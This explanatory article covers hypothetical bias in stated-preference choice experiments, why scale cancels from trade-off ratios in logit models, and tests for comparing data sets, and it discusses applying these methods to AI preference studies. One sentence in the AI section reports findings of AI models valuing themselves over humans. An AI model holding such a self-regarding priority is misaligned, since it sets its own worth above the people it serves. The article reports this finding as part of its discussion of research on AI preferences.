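# Trusting trade-off ratios when absolute values are biased: scale correction, from human surveys to AI systems

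## The problem: unreliable amounts, possibly reliable trade-offs

Economists who want to know what people value often ask them to choose between hypothetical products, policies or medical treatments. This method is cheap, and it may be the only one available for something that does not exist yet. But people answer such questions differently from the way they spend. For example, a shopper might say in a survey that she would pay up to $9 for an ordinary ribeye steak and up to $12 for a more tender one, but pay no more than $5 and $8 at a real meat counter. If the shop charges $7 and $10, her survey answers imply that she will buy a steak, but she buys neither. Yet in both the survey and the shop, she is willing to pay $3 more for the tender steak.

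The shopper and her prices are made up, but a real experiment found a similar pattern. In *Are Choice Experiments Incentive Compatible?*, Lusk and Schroeder (2004) had separate groups of consumers choose among ribeye steaks of differing quality, some hypothetically and some for actual payment. Consumers making hypothetical choices said they would buy steak more often than paying consumers did, which implied too high a value for having a steak at all. However, the value of a change in quality generally did not differ significantly between the two settings, though the study could have missed a modest difference.

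### The vocabulary

A *stated preference* is what a respondent says or chooses when the answer has no consequences for them, like the shopper's $9. A *revealed preference* is what they choose when the choice does have consequences, like walking away from the counter.

A *choice experiment* is a survey in which respondents repeatedly choose between options that differ in several attributes, usually including price. Alfnes and Steine, in *None-Of-These Bias in Hypothetical Choice Experiments*, ran one on salmon in Norway. In each round, participants saw two packs of fillets that differed in colour, with posted prices of, say, 36 and 48 kroner, and ticked one pack or "none of these". Colours and prices changed from round to round. The researcher uses a statistical model to estimate how strongly each attribute influenced the choices, and so never has to ask what a redder fillet is worth.

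The same format can also produce revealed preferences. The experimenter tells participants that one round will be drawn at random at the end and that they must buy whatever they picked in it. Because any round might be drawn, participants have an incentive to choose honestly in all of them.

*Total willingness to pay* is the most a respondent would pay for an option rather than go without it. In the survey, this was $9 for the ordinary steak. *Marginal willingness to pay* is the most a respondent would pay for a change in one attribute, here $3 for tenderness. It is a special case of the *trade-off ratio* (economists call this the marginal rate of substitution), which is how much of one attribute a respondent gives up for a unit of another. Neither attribute has to be money. For example, a commuter who accepts up to ten more minutes on the train for a guaranteed seat has a trade-off ratio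 between minutes and seats.

"Ratio" here means the rate at which the shopper trades dollars for tenderness, which is the same in the survey and at the counter. The ratio of her totals is 12 to 9 in the survey but 8 to 5 at the counter.

Finally, *hypothetical bias* is the difference in a measured value that arises because the choice was hypothetical. The steak buyer overstates, but the term should also cover understatement, which many older definitions exclude. In several road-pricing studies, drivers valued saved travel time less in surveys than when they paid real tolls.

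### The review behind the finding

The broadest statement of the steak pattern comes from Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. They searched the Web of Science database twice, once for "hypothetical bias" alone (429 publications) and once for choice-experiment terms combined with "hypothetical bias" or "external validity" (235 publications), and followed citations in both directions to catch what the searches had missed. An article qualified only if it compared at least one measure from a choice model, such as willingness to pay or a predicted market share, across two data sets, one hypothetical and the other more realistic. They left out auctions and contingent valuation, the older method that asks people more directly what they would pay for a good. That left 57 journal articles. Where a study found significant bias on one measure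 and negligible bias on another, they classed it as mixed. Their verdicts, added up by field, come to this:

| Field | Studies | Significant bias | Mixed | No significant bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Consumer goods | 18 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Health | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Transport | 14 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 57 | 31 | 8 | 18 |

Hypothetical bias is common in choice experiments, but how common depends heavily on the subject. The steak study is in the "mixed" column, which includes studies with biased totals but unbiased trade-offs.

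Haghani and colleagues conclude that, across the disciplines, many studies show bias in total willingness to pay and in opt-in rates (how often respondents take something rather than nothing) but not in trade-off ratios, "subject to scale correction". Scale correction is needed because one data set can be more random than another, which shrinks or stretches all the coefficients of a choice model together. The analyst has to allow for this before comparing coefficients between data sets.

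Stated amounts might be unreliable while trade-offs remain reliable because a respondent who won't have to pay has little to lose by saying yes. This general pull towards buying makes every steak look more valuable. It need not favour the tender steak over the ordinary one, so it can drop out when the researcher subtracts one steak's value from the other's. Choice modellers represent this pull with a separate term, the *opt-in constant*. Whether that term captures all the bias has to be tested by experiment.

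Haghani and colleagues say "many" but don't say how many. Few of the 57 studies report total and marginal willingness to pay side by side, which would be the most useful comparison. In a good share of the studies listed under "significant bias", the marginal values themselves were wrong. Several of these studies were about goods with a moral side, such as environmental donations and ethically produced tea.

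Studies in this literature also differ in what they count as a "real" choice. Haghani and colleagues sort the settings into five degrees of realism, from an online survey to behaviour that researchers observe without the subject's knowledge. Counting a further dozen studies from psychology and brain imaging, 39 took as their benchmark an experiment in which the choices had some consequence, typically the random draw described above. Only 7 used naturally occurring behaviour. The evidence is therefore mostly that trade-offs carry over from surveys to laboratory experiments with money at stake. Whether they also carry over from the laboratory to ordinary life has been tested much less.

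### Amounts, ratios and rankings

Saying that a survey is right can mean that it has the right amounts, the right trade-off ratios, or the right ranking. Suppose the shopper's butcher also sells a third, even better steak, and we compare what she actually pays with the results of three imaginary surveys.

| | Ordinary | Tender | Best | Premium, tender over ordinary | Premium, best over tender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
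| At the counter | $5 | $8 | $9 | $3 | $1 |
| Survey A | $9 | $12 | $13 | $3 | $1 |
| Survey B | $9 | $12 | $18 | $3 | $6 |
| Survey C | $9 | $12 | $11 | $3 | –$1 |

In Survey A, every amount is off by $4, but every premium is right. Survey B ranks the steaks correctly, but a butcher who relied on it would badly overprice the best one. Survey C gets even the order wrong.

Correct amounts give correct premiums by subtraction, and correct premiums are enough to rank the steaks. But a correct ranking does not guarantee correct premiums, nor do correct premiums guarantee correct amounts. Careless readers tend to check that two rankings agree and then assume that the sizes of the gaps agree too. Survey A's correct ranking also leaves out the option of buying nothing. Where that option ranks among the steaks at a given set of prices depends on the amounts, so a survey with perfect trade-off ratios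 can still be useless for predicting sales.

Bias can also distort some ratios and not others. If people give price half as much weight in a hypothetical choice as they would in a real purchase, every premium in dollars doubles, but the rate at which they would give up leanness for tenderness doesn't change. Haghani and colleagues observe that the only two transport studies without significant bias did not involve money, and they leave open whether that is the reason. This is weak evidence, because both studies draw on the same data about the routes pedestrians take in an evacuation.

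### Why the question arises for AI systems

Researchers now put questions of this kind to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. This was a *forced choice*: the models had to answer "A" or "B" and could not abstain or declare a tie. From the answers, the researchers computed a utility for each outcome and then studied exchange rates. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms and worked out what a harbour view or a refundable booking was worth in money. *PriceBench* (2026) reports how many dollars AI booking agents will spend for one more point of review score.

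In most of this work, models face no consequences for their answers. Mazeika and colleagues describe stated preference as their primary method, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticize most studies of AI preferences for this. In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they picked. Those choices are revealed preferences in the sense defined above, though the stake is the work itself, which is odd by human standards.

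Labels in this literature can mislead. *Mind the Gap* (2026) contrasts "stated" with "revealed" values in language models, but its "revealed" values come from choices in described dilemmas, which are just as hypothetical as the abstract questions used for "stated" values. It therefore compares two kinds of stated preference and does not test for hypothetical bias.

"Preference" here means a disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang and colleagues use the word this way to set aside the question of whether models are conscious or feel pleasure.

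A second reason to ask whose preference an experiment has measured is that researchers study language models' choices for different purposes. Some use the models as cheap stand-ins for human respondents: they ask a model to answer as consumers would, and succeed if its answers match those of real consumers. Others measure the model's own dispositions, for which no human answer counts as correct. Reusens and colleagues state that they are measuring the model's dispositions and that they include human values only as a reference. But their prompt casts the model as an assistant deciding for a user, and in the baseline condition the prompt gives no information about that user. A model that pays extra for the view may be disposed to choose views, or it may be predicting what a typical hotel guest would like. This difference hardly matters for predicting what the assistant will book, but it matters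 a good deal for applying the result to choices the model makes when there is no user.

Absolute amounts are less reliable for AI systems than for shoppers. A language model has no wages to budget, and it is unclear what its total willingness to pay for a hotel room would even mean. A forced choice between two rooms cannot measure that total, because staying at home is not an option. Such a study can produce trade-off ratios, such as the price of a view, or a ranking, as when *Mind the Gap* ranks 16 values. The more alarming results are also ratios or rankings. When Mazeika and colleagues report cases of AIs that value themselves over humans, the claim is about relative worth, so it would still hold under any error that inflated both sides equally.

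The human finding is attractive because, if trade-off ratios are reliable where amounts are not, researchers could compare the priorities of two AI systems without trusting either system's absolute values. The human evidence supports this only in part. Algebra can remove differences in randomness for any respondent, human or not, whose choices fit the model. But economists observed in people with money at stake that the remaining bias often affects the decision to buy and not the trade-offs, and this pattern needs separate evidence in language models.

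## Why scale cancels out of a ratio

### From noisy choices to coefficients

Economists who analyse choice experiments usually start from *random utility*. They assume that the value of an option to a person, its utility, is the sum of a systematic part V, which depends on the option's attributes, and a random part ε, which the researcher cannot observe:

U = V + ε

For a steak, the systematic part might be

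V = opt-in constant + (quality coefficient × quality) + (price coefficient × price)

while buying nothing has a V of zero. The random part covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a misread label, a passing mood or a feature of the steak that the model leaves out. The shopper picks whichever option has the highest U.

Since the researcher cannot see ε, the best she can do is predict probabilities, and for that she has to assume something about how ε varies. The *logit* model, the workhorse of the field, assumes that ε is independent from one option to the next and has the same distribution for all of them, a slightly lopsided bell curve known as the extreme value distribution. The probability that the shopper picks option i is then

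P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / [exp(μV₁) + exp(μV₂) + … + exp(μVₙ)]

where the sum in brackets runs over all the options on offer and μ is the scale parameter. The variance of the noise, as given in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, is

variance of ε = π² / (6μ²)

so its standard deviation is about 1.28/μ, and doubling the scale halves the noise. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, works out the extremes. As the scale approaches zero, the attributes stop mattering and every option becomes equally likely. As it grows without limit, the shopper always picks the option with the highest V.

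In the formula, μ appears only as a multiplier of V, so it multiplies every coefficient inside V. A shopper with coefficients of 2 for quality and −0.5 for price and a scale of 1 therefore behaves exactly like one with coefficients of 1 and −0.25 and a scale of 2. However much choice data they have, researchers can estimate only the product of the scale and each coefficient, so estimation software sets the scale to 1 and reports the products. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though nobody can estimate it from a single data set.

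Dividing one product by another removes the problem:

(μ × quality coefficient) / (μ × price coefficient) = quality coefficient / price coefficient

Because price lowers utility, the marginal willingness to pay for quality is this ratio with its sign flipped. Scale cancels in the same way from the trade-off ratio between any two attributes.

### The steak example in numbers

Suppose a butcher sells ordinary steaks (quality 0) and tender ones (quality 1). One group of shoppers chooses with real money. Their quality coefficient is 2, their price coefficient is −0.5 per dollar, their opt-in constant is 1 and their scale is 1. A second group answers a survey. They have the same tastes but are more inclined to buy, so their constant is 3. They also choose more consistently, so their scale is 1.5. The researcher can estimate the coefficients and the constant only after they have been multiplied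 by the scale, so her survey estimates are 3 for quality, −0.75 for price and 4.5 for the constant.

| | Real choices | Survey, as estimated | Survey, divided by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality coefficient | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Price coefficient, per dollar | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Opt-in constant | 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Marginal value of quality | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Total value of a tender steak | $6 | $10 | $10 |

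The marginal value of quality is $4 in both the shop (2/0.5) and the survey (3/0.75). Survey respondents do not care 50% more about tenderness, nor are they 50% more sensitive to price, even though both raw coefficients are 50% larger in the survey.

To find a total value, Alfnes and Steine subtract the utility of "none of these" from the utility of the product and divide the difference by the negative of the price coefficient. Here that gives (1 + 2)/0.5 = $6 for real choices and (4.5 + 3)/0.75 = $10 for the survey.

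Scale correction leaves inflated totals like this one unchanged. Total willingness to pay is also a ratio, so the scale has already cancelled out of it, and dividing the survey estimates by 1.5 still gives $10. The error is in the opt-in constant. Survey respondents have two extra units of utility for buying any steak, which adds $4 to the total at half a unit per dollar.

Rewriting the two models in dollars makes this plainer:

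Real choices: 0.5 × ($2 + $4 × quality − price)

Survey: 0.75 × ($6 + $4 × quality − price)

The number in front of the brackets combines scale and price sensitivity. The terms inside the brackets are all amounts of money, and the only one that differs is the value of an ordinary steak, which is $2 in the shop and $6 in the survey.

So neither distortion affects the $4 premium, because subtraction removes the constant and division removes the scale. For a total, division still removes the scale, but the constant remains because the shopper is comparing a steak, which has the constant, with nothing, which doesn't.

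Changing the scale cannot raise the chance of a purchase from below 50% to above it either. At a price of $7, the model gives a 38% chance that a real shopper buys the tender steak when the only alternative is buying nothing. Raising only the scale, to 1.5, lowers that chance to 32%, because a more consistent shopper more reliably rejects a steak that costs more than it is worth to her. Raising only the constant, to 3, increases the chance to 82%, and making both changes increases it to 90%. If people buy far more often in the survey than in the shop at prices above what the steak is really worth to them, a researcher should therefore suspect the constant.

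Scale correction does matter for comparing raw coefficients, including the opt-in constants. The raw constants are 4.5 and 1, but on a common scale they are 3 and 1, so without the correction the researcher would overstate how much the survey inflated the tendency to buy. The correction also matters whenever she fits one model to data that differ in randomness.

### Ratios from data with mixed scales

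The cancellation assumes that one scale multiplies both coefficients in the ratio. If a researcher fits a single model to a mix of careful and careless answers, even the ratios can be wrong.

Bradley and Daly, in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, analysed how 302 bus commuters in Stockholm each ranked nine versions of a bus service that differed in fare, punctuality, travel time and whether the passenger had to change buses. Analysts often treat such a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Bradley and Daly gave each rank its own scale. The scale fell unevenly from 1 for the top choice to 0.24 for the eighth, so people ordered the options they disliked much more haphazardly than the ones they liked.

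Using a separate scale for each rank changed the ratios. Having to change buses was about 0.6 times as bad as a 20% fare increase when all ranks shared one scale, but slightly worse than the fare increase when each rank had its own. To check that their method had not created the differences in scale, Bradley and Daly simulated rankings with constant noise, and the differences disappeared. However, separate coefficients for each rank fitted the real data even better, so something besides randomness also changed as people worked down the list.

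In their other case, a survey for Dutch Railways, 234 people each made about 13 choices between pairs of train services. Here too the scale fell as respondents went on, to roughly a third of its early value by the twelfth and thirteenth choices, presumably because they got tired. But this time the estimated value of a minute of travel time was about 0.19 guilders whether or not the model allowed for the fall in scale. This is probably because the pairs came in random order, so respondents judged the same sorts of trains when tired as when fresh. In the Stockholm rankings, by contrast, the noisiest answers were always about the options people liked least.

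### Testing whether two data sets share the same tastes

If two groups have the same tastes and differ only in scale, every coefficient in one data set is the same multiple of its counterpart in the other. Estimates never fit this pattern perfectly, so the researcher must test whether the deviations are larger than chance would produce. Swait and Louviere published the standard test in 1993. It uses the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model assigns to the choices people made. A value closer to zero means a better fit. Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing* sets out the steps for practitioners as follows.

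1. Fit the model to each data set separately and add up the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit one model to both data sets with the same coefficients but a free relative scale. To do this, multiply every variable in one data set by a trial number, refit, and keep the number that gives the best log-likelihood.
3. Take the loss in log-likelihood between steps 1 and 2, double it, and compare it with a chi-squared distribution. If the loss is too big to put down to chance, conclude that tastes differ and stop.
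4. Otherwise, fit both data sets once more with equal scales. Double the further loss and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A large loss now means that the two groups have the same tastes but differ in randomness.

The order matters because the relative scale is the common factor that multiplies one group's coefficients to give the other's. If tastes differ, no such factor exists, so it is unclear which group's choices are more random. The procedure therefore can never show that two groups differ in both tastes and scale.

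With K shared coefficients, step 3 uses K − 1 degrees of freedom, because separate models need 2K coefficients and the joint model needs K plus one relative scale. K coefficients also have K − 1 independent ratios, so step 3 tests whether all the trade-off ratios agree at once. In the steak example, the researcher would give each data set its own opt-in constant and share only quality and price, which leaves one degree of freedom for one ratio. Sawtooth Software gives K + 1 degrees of freedom instead, which makes the test too lenient. With five shared coefficients, this would raise the 5% threshold from 9.49 to 12.59.

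Alfnes and Steine ran the test on their salmon data. Their software could not estimate the relative scale, so they searched for it by hand, starting at 1.0 and moving in steps of 0.1. The survey choices were slightly less random than the real ones, with a relative scale between 1.14 and 1.23 depending on the sample. In the full sample, the test, with eight shared parameters and seven degrees of freedom, found no significant evidence of different tastes (p = 0.19). But when they left out the 15 people who had never bought anything in the real rounds, the test rejected equal tastes (p = 0.01). When they tested the price coefficient and the constant for "none of these" separately, only the constant differed significantly between survey and real choices.

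#### When the test passes and tastes still differ

A non-significant result in step 3 is weak evidence of shared tastes if one data set is very noisy. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show this with simulated people whose tastes they set themselves. Group A cared about four attributes, with coefficients of 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. Group B ignored the first two attributes, had coefficients of 1 and −1 for the others, and chose with much more noise. Each group had 5,000 members.

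The two separate models had a combined log-likelihood of −10,929.05, and the joint model with a free scale matched it almost exactly, giving a test statistic of 0.02 against a threshold of 7.81. Forcing the scales to be equal lowered the log-likelihood to −10,941.14, a highly significant loss. By the rules of the test, the groups had the same tastes and differed only in consistency, with group B less consistent at a relative scale of 0.32.

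That conclusion is false. Group A would give up some of the third attribute to get more of the first, while group B would give up none. But group B's choices were so noisy that, even with 5,000 people, a small coefficient was hard to tell from zero.

Davis and colleagues also tried an extreme case with real data, from a survey of 318 people about ways to compensate for damage to marine wildlife. They compared 68 respondents who seemed to be answering at random with the other 250. When the scale was allowed to differ between the groups, the test narrowly failed to reject equal tastes (p = 0.08). The estimated relative scale of the random group was 0.00000002. A scale that close to zero shrinks every coefficient almost to zero, so random answers are compatible with any tastes.

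Researchers should look at each group's own coefficients and their uncertainty as well as the test result. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the joint model's coefficients on every group's scale. In their simulation, all four attributes were significant on group A's scale but only two were on group B's, so a researcher who reported only group A's version would miss the difference.

### Estimating stated and revealed preferences together

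Researchers often fit one model to both survey answers and real choices, because each kind of data has gaps that the other can fill. *Estimating Recreation Benefits through Joint Estimation of Revealed and Stated Preference* (Whitehead and Lew, 2016) does this for 204 people who fish in the sea off Southeast Alaska. Real trips give good evidence on how cost affects where people fish, because the anglers paid for them. But expected catches at real sites do not vary much from one angler to another, so it is hard to work out how much an extra fish is worth. In a survey, the researcher can vary the catch at will, but respondents may give too little weight to a cost they will never have to pay.

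Bradley and Daly write the joint model as two utility functions, one for survey choices and one for real choices. The functions share some coefficients, and others belong to only one data set. The researcher multiplies the whole utility function of one data set by a relative scale and estimates that scale together with the coefficients. The data sets need at least two coefficients in common. With only one, any difference in it between the data sets could be a difference in scale, so the researcher couldn't check whether tastes agree.

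The opt-in constant is an obvious candidate to estimate separately for each data source. In the steak example, a joint model would recover the shared quality and price coefficients, a relative scale of 1.5, and constants of 1 for the shop and 3 for the survey. A butcher who wants to forecast sales should then use the shop's constant of 1. The survey helps measure the value of tenderness, but the right constant can come only from real purchases, which may not exist for a product that isn't on sale yet.

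The theory does not determine which data set should be noisier. Bradley and Daly expected survey choices to be less random, because the experimenter controls what respondents see. Whitehead and Lew say that survey choices typically have more unexplained variance, perhaps because the task is unfamiliar. A researcher should therefore estimate the relative scale instead of assuming which data set is noisier.

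#### The nested-logit method and its critics

For years, most researchers estimated the relative scale with software meant for a different purpose, fitting *nested* logit models. A nested logit model sorts similar options into groups, or nests, such as bus and train under "public transport", and lets the amount of noise differ between nests. To combine data sets, the researcher puts the options from real choices in one nest and fixes its scale at 1. Each survey option goes into its own nest, and the researcher estimates a single scale shared by all these nests. That estimate is the relative scale of the survey data. The nests don't represent any decision a person makes, and practitioners call the method the nested logit "trick".

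Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007) object in *Combining RP and SP data* (revealed and stated preference data) that the trick treats every observation as independent. In a typical study, the same person answers several survey questions and also supplies the real choice. Someone who loves driving will favour the car in all of them. Ten answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from ten people, so a model that counts them as equal will usually make its estimates look more precise than they are.

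Their alternative is a *mixed* logit model, which lets coefficients vary from person to person and lets a person's answers be related. To measure relative scale, they add random constants that average zero to the survey options, estimate the standard deviation of these constants, and divide 1.28255 by it. The number 1.28255 is π/√6, the standard deviation of the logit noise when the scale is 1. They tested the method on commuters in six Australian cities. With the scale of the real-choice data fixed at 1, the estimated scale of the survey's car options was almost 3, but this estimate was so imprecise that Hensher and colleagues saw no serious difference in scale between the two kinds of data.

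The choice of model can change estimates of willingness to pay. Whitehead and Lew preferred the mixed model to the nested-logit trick, and several other models they tried gave higher estimates than the mixed model.

Joint estimation forces the shared coefficients to be equal, so it cannot by itself show that they are. Whitehead and Lew mention that von Haefen and Phaneuf rejected this equality in a 2008 reanalysis of earlier recreation data. A researcher who fits a joint model without testing for equality will get a single set of trade-off ratios, which may be a compromise that fits neither the survey answers nor real choices.

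### When the price coefficient is weak

Dividing by the price coefficient gives an unreliable estimate if that coefficient could plausibly be close to zero. Suppose the butcher's researcher estimates the price coefficient at −0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. This is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.89 to −0.11. Even if she knew the quality coefficient was exactly 2, the value of tenderness could be anywhere from $2.24 to $18.50. The estimate of $4 is much closer to the bottom of that range than the top.

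The most common way to put an interval round a ratio is the *delta method*, which approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimate. Daly, Hess and Ortúzar (2023), in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, give the formula. Writing b for the attribute's coefficient, c for the price coefficient, s for their standard errors and cov for their covariance,

standard error of b/c = |b/c| × √( s_b²/b² + s_c²/c² − 2cov/(bc) )

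With a standard error of 0.2 for both coefficients and no covariance, the delta method gives a standard error of $1.65 for the ratio and an interval from about $0.80 to $7.20. Delta-method intervals are always symmetric, so this one misses the long upper tail.

Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, think the problem is serious. They took two coefficients, each estimated at 1 and only just significant at the 5% level, with a correlation of 0.5. The delta method gave an interval for the ratio from 0 to 2. They then used the Krinsky–Robb method, which draws pairs of coefficients from a normal distribution around the estimates and computes the ratio for each pair. The middle 95% of these ratios ran from about −0.5 to 4.3. Their standard deviation never settled, going from 0.82 with 100 draws to 303 with a million and 12,770 with 100 million,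 because an occasional draw puts the price coefficient almost at zero and makes the ratio huge. Fieller's method, which permits infinite intervals, could not rule out any positive value.

Carson and Czajkowski propose writing the price coefficient as an exponential, so that it can never reach zero or change sign. Daly and colleagues reject both this remedy and the diagnosis behind it. They argue that Carson and Czajkowski treat the estimates as exactly normal, when in theory the estimates only approach normality as the sample grows. In that limit, the delta formula gives the correct standard error. They add that forcing the sign of the price coefficient hides a useful warning, since a wrong sign can mean, for example, that expensive products are better in some way the model has missed.

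Daly and colleagues are right about large samples, but their result offers little assurance for small ones. Carson and Czajkowski cite an old rule of thumb that the delta method is adequate only if the price coefficient is more than 8.75 times its standard error, and say applied work seldom meets it. In most of the simulations in Hole's (2007) *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay*, however, the delta, Fieller, Krinsky–Robb and bootstrap methods gave similar and reasonably accurate intervals. (The bootstrap re-estimates the model on many resampled versions of the data.) The delta method was the most accurate on well-behaved data, and the bootstrap did better on noisy data. But Carson and Czajkowski point out that simulations like Hole's mostly assume a strong price coefficient, in which case the methods should agree.

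A researcher can also estimate willingness to pay directly, using the dollar version of the model. This is convenient because the software outputs the $4 with its standard error, but it adds no information. Daly and colleagues show that, in models where everyone has the same coefficients, this standard error is identical to the one from the delta formula.

If the price coefficient is weak in either the survey data or the real-choice data, the interval around that trade-off ratio will be wide. The two ratios will then probably not differ significantly, even if the survey ratio is badly distorted. "No significant difference" is good evidence that the ratios match only when the intervals are narrow enough to exclude a difference that would matter.

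### Differences among individuals

So far we have assumed that everyone in a data set has the same tastes and the same scale. Real people differ in both, and several research groups have tried to measure these differences separately. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* is the best-known attempt. It starts from the suggestion that much of the apparent variation in tastes is variation in scale, meaning that some consumers choose more randomly than others.

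In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose argue that choices alone cannot separate differences in scale from differences in taste. Suppose one shopper has estimated coefficients of 2 for quality and −0.5 for price, and another has 4 and −0.5. Their tastes must differ, because the first would pay $4 for the same improvement in quality that the second would pay $8 for. But the second shopper might care twice as much about quality and be equally random, or she might care half as much about price and be half as random. Each estimated coefficient is a taste multiplied by scale, so both descriptions give the same coefficients and predict the same choices. When a more elaborate model fits better, Hess and Rose attribute the improvement to a more flexible spread of coefficients, not to the isolation of scale.

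*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) makes the same point with appliance buyers. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, so the two coefficients are positively correlated. Differences in scale have the same effect, since a more consistent chooser has larger coefficients for everything. Buyers who dislike borrowing lower the correlation, because they want the rebate but not the loan. A researcher who estimates a correlation of 0.3 cannot divide it among these causes.

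This matters less to anyone who only wants trade-off ratios, because the two shoppers' values of $4 and $8 are the same under either description. Hess and Rose also exempt models in which scale depends on something the researcher can observe, such as which data set an answer came from, though they warn that differences in taste can still affect the estimated scale.

If the price coefficient varies across people and can come close to zero for some of them, the average willingness to pay may not be finite. *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models* (Daly, Hess and Train, 2012) shows that whether the average is finite depends on the distribution the researcher assumes for that coefficient. This problem differs from an imprecise estimate because collecting more data does not fix it.

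Scale can also affect a ratio when coefficients are averaged across people. Suppose half the shoppers have coefficients of 2 for tenderness and −0.5 for price, and so value tenderness at $4, while the other half have 1.5 and −1.5 and value it at $1. The average coefficients are 1.75 and −1, which gives a ratio of $1.75. Now suppose the first half choose twice as consistently in a survey, so that their coefficients double to 4 and −1, while the other half's stay the same. The averages become 2.75 and −1.25, and the ratio rises to $2.20. Each shopper's own trade-off is unchanged, but the group's ratio has risen by about 25% because the people who value tenderness most now carry more weight in the average.

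## Human experiments in which the ratios held

### How much people overstate amounts

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) gathered 28 studies that measured willingness to pay both hypothetically and with real money, using the same type of question for both. The studies gave 83 pairs of values. The median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, and 70% of the ratios were below 2. The mean was 2.60 because the ten largest ratios averaged 10.3, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. One study supplied 17 of the pairs. When Murphy and colleagues averaged similar observations within each study, the median rose to 1.50.

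Haghani and colleagues report that other meta-analyses found typical ratios from 1.2 to 3.13. The choice of studies probably explains part of this gap. The meta-analysis that found 3.13 built on an older data set, which included two kinds of data that Murphy and colleagues left out: the prices people demanded for giving something up, and some pairs in which the hypothetical and real questions took different forms.

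They also found that the bias grows with the amount. Their simplest model predicts a ratio of 1.84 at the median hypothetical value in their data, $7.18, and 2.59 at the mean, $26.55. Some of this increase may be automatic, because the hypothetical value is the numerator of the ratio, so anything that raises it, including chance, also raises the ratio.

The evidence is mixed on whether asking people to choose, rather than name an amount, reduces the bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in choice-based formats. But Haghani and colleagues cite one later meta-analysis that found no such advantage and another in which indirect methods overstated values more than direct questions did.

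These ratios mostly compare totals. To see what happens to trade-offs, we need experiments that estimate the value of separate attributes in both settings.

### Steak and salmon

The steak experiment by Lusk and Schroeder is still the clearest case in which hypothetical choices inflated totals but left premiums unchanged. Only the steaks' prices changed from question to question, so the premium for a better steak depends on the price difference that made people switch steaks, while the total depends on the price at which they stopped buying. Separate groups made the hypothetical and the paid choices, so nobody could repeat their survey answers when paying to look consistent. However, chance differences between the groups add noise, which can hide a modest bias in premiums.

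In Alfnes and Steine's salmon experiment, 114 participants made 20 real choices between packs of fillets on ice and 10 hypothetical choices between photographs of fillets. Each participant then drew one of the real choices to be binding and paid for any fish they had chosen in it out of the 300 kroner they had received for coming.

People chose to buy more often when the choices were hypothetical. In the first ten real rounds, 32 people chose "none of these" at least eight times, compared with only seven people in the ten hypothetical rounds. Of the 58 people who took a pack in every hypothetical round, nine refused both packs in at least 18 of the 20 real ones.

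The table shows the estimated values in kroner per kilogram. The sample for each condition excludes people who never took a pack in that condition. Higher colour numbers mean redder fish, and each premium is relative to the next paler colour.

| Colour | Total, real | Total, hypothetical | Ratio of totals | Premium, real | Premium, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 29 | 66 | 2.3 | – | – |
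| 23 | 116 | 166 | 1.4 | 87 | 99 |
| 25 | 142 | 195 | 1.4 | 26 | 29 |
| 27 | 157 | 213 | 1.3 | 15 | 18 |
| 29 | 158 | 213 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every hypothetical premium is about 14% higher than the corresponding real one. The percentage is the same for every colour because the model uses the same colour coefficients for both data sets and allows only the price coefficient and the constant for "none of these" to differ. The real and hypothetical premiums in the table therefore differ only because of the price coefficient, which was −3.36 for real choices and −2.95 for hypothetical ones after scale correction.

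That difference was far from significant (p = 0.55), but the estimates are imprecise. The test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.68 for the difference. If we treat the real coefficient as exact, the 95% interval for hypothetical premiums runs from about a fifth below the real ones to twice the real ones. So the experiment could have missed a bias in premiums as large as the bias it found in totals.

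The point estimates also don't fully fit the description "inflated totals, unbiased margins". The hypothetical total for colour 25 is 53 kroner too high, about 33 from the constant and about 20 from the weaker response to price. But when Alfnes and Steine restricted both data sets to the 99 people who had taken a pack in at least one real round, the two price coefficients were almost identical (−3.44 and −3.43), so all the excess came from the constant.

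Two features of the design make agreement more likely. The same people answered both the real and the hypothetical questions, which Alfnes and Steine acknowledge makes a study more likely to find no bias. The hypothetical rounds also came after at least ten real ones, so everyone had already practised choosing with money at stake.

### Donations

Carlsson and Martinsson (1999), in *Do Hypothetical and Actual Willingness to Pay Differ in Choice Experiments?*, studied donations to environmental projects. They asked 35 Swedish economics students to make choices such as whether to take 35 kronor and give 175 to the rainforest, or take 50 and give 150 to the Baltic Sea. After 16 hypothetical choices, the students learned that they would make 16 more and that one of these would be carried out. The researchers paid out the cash and sent the donation to a World Wildlife Fund project.

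In the hypothetical part, the students would give up 0.63 kronor of their own for each extra krona donated, compared with 0.56 in the real part. Carlsson and Martinsson could not reject the hypothesis that the two values were equal, and concluded that choice experiments do not seem to suffer from overstatement.

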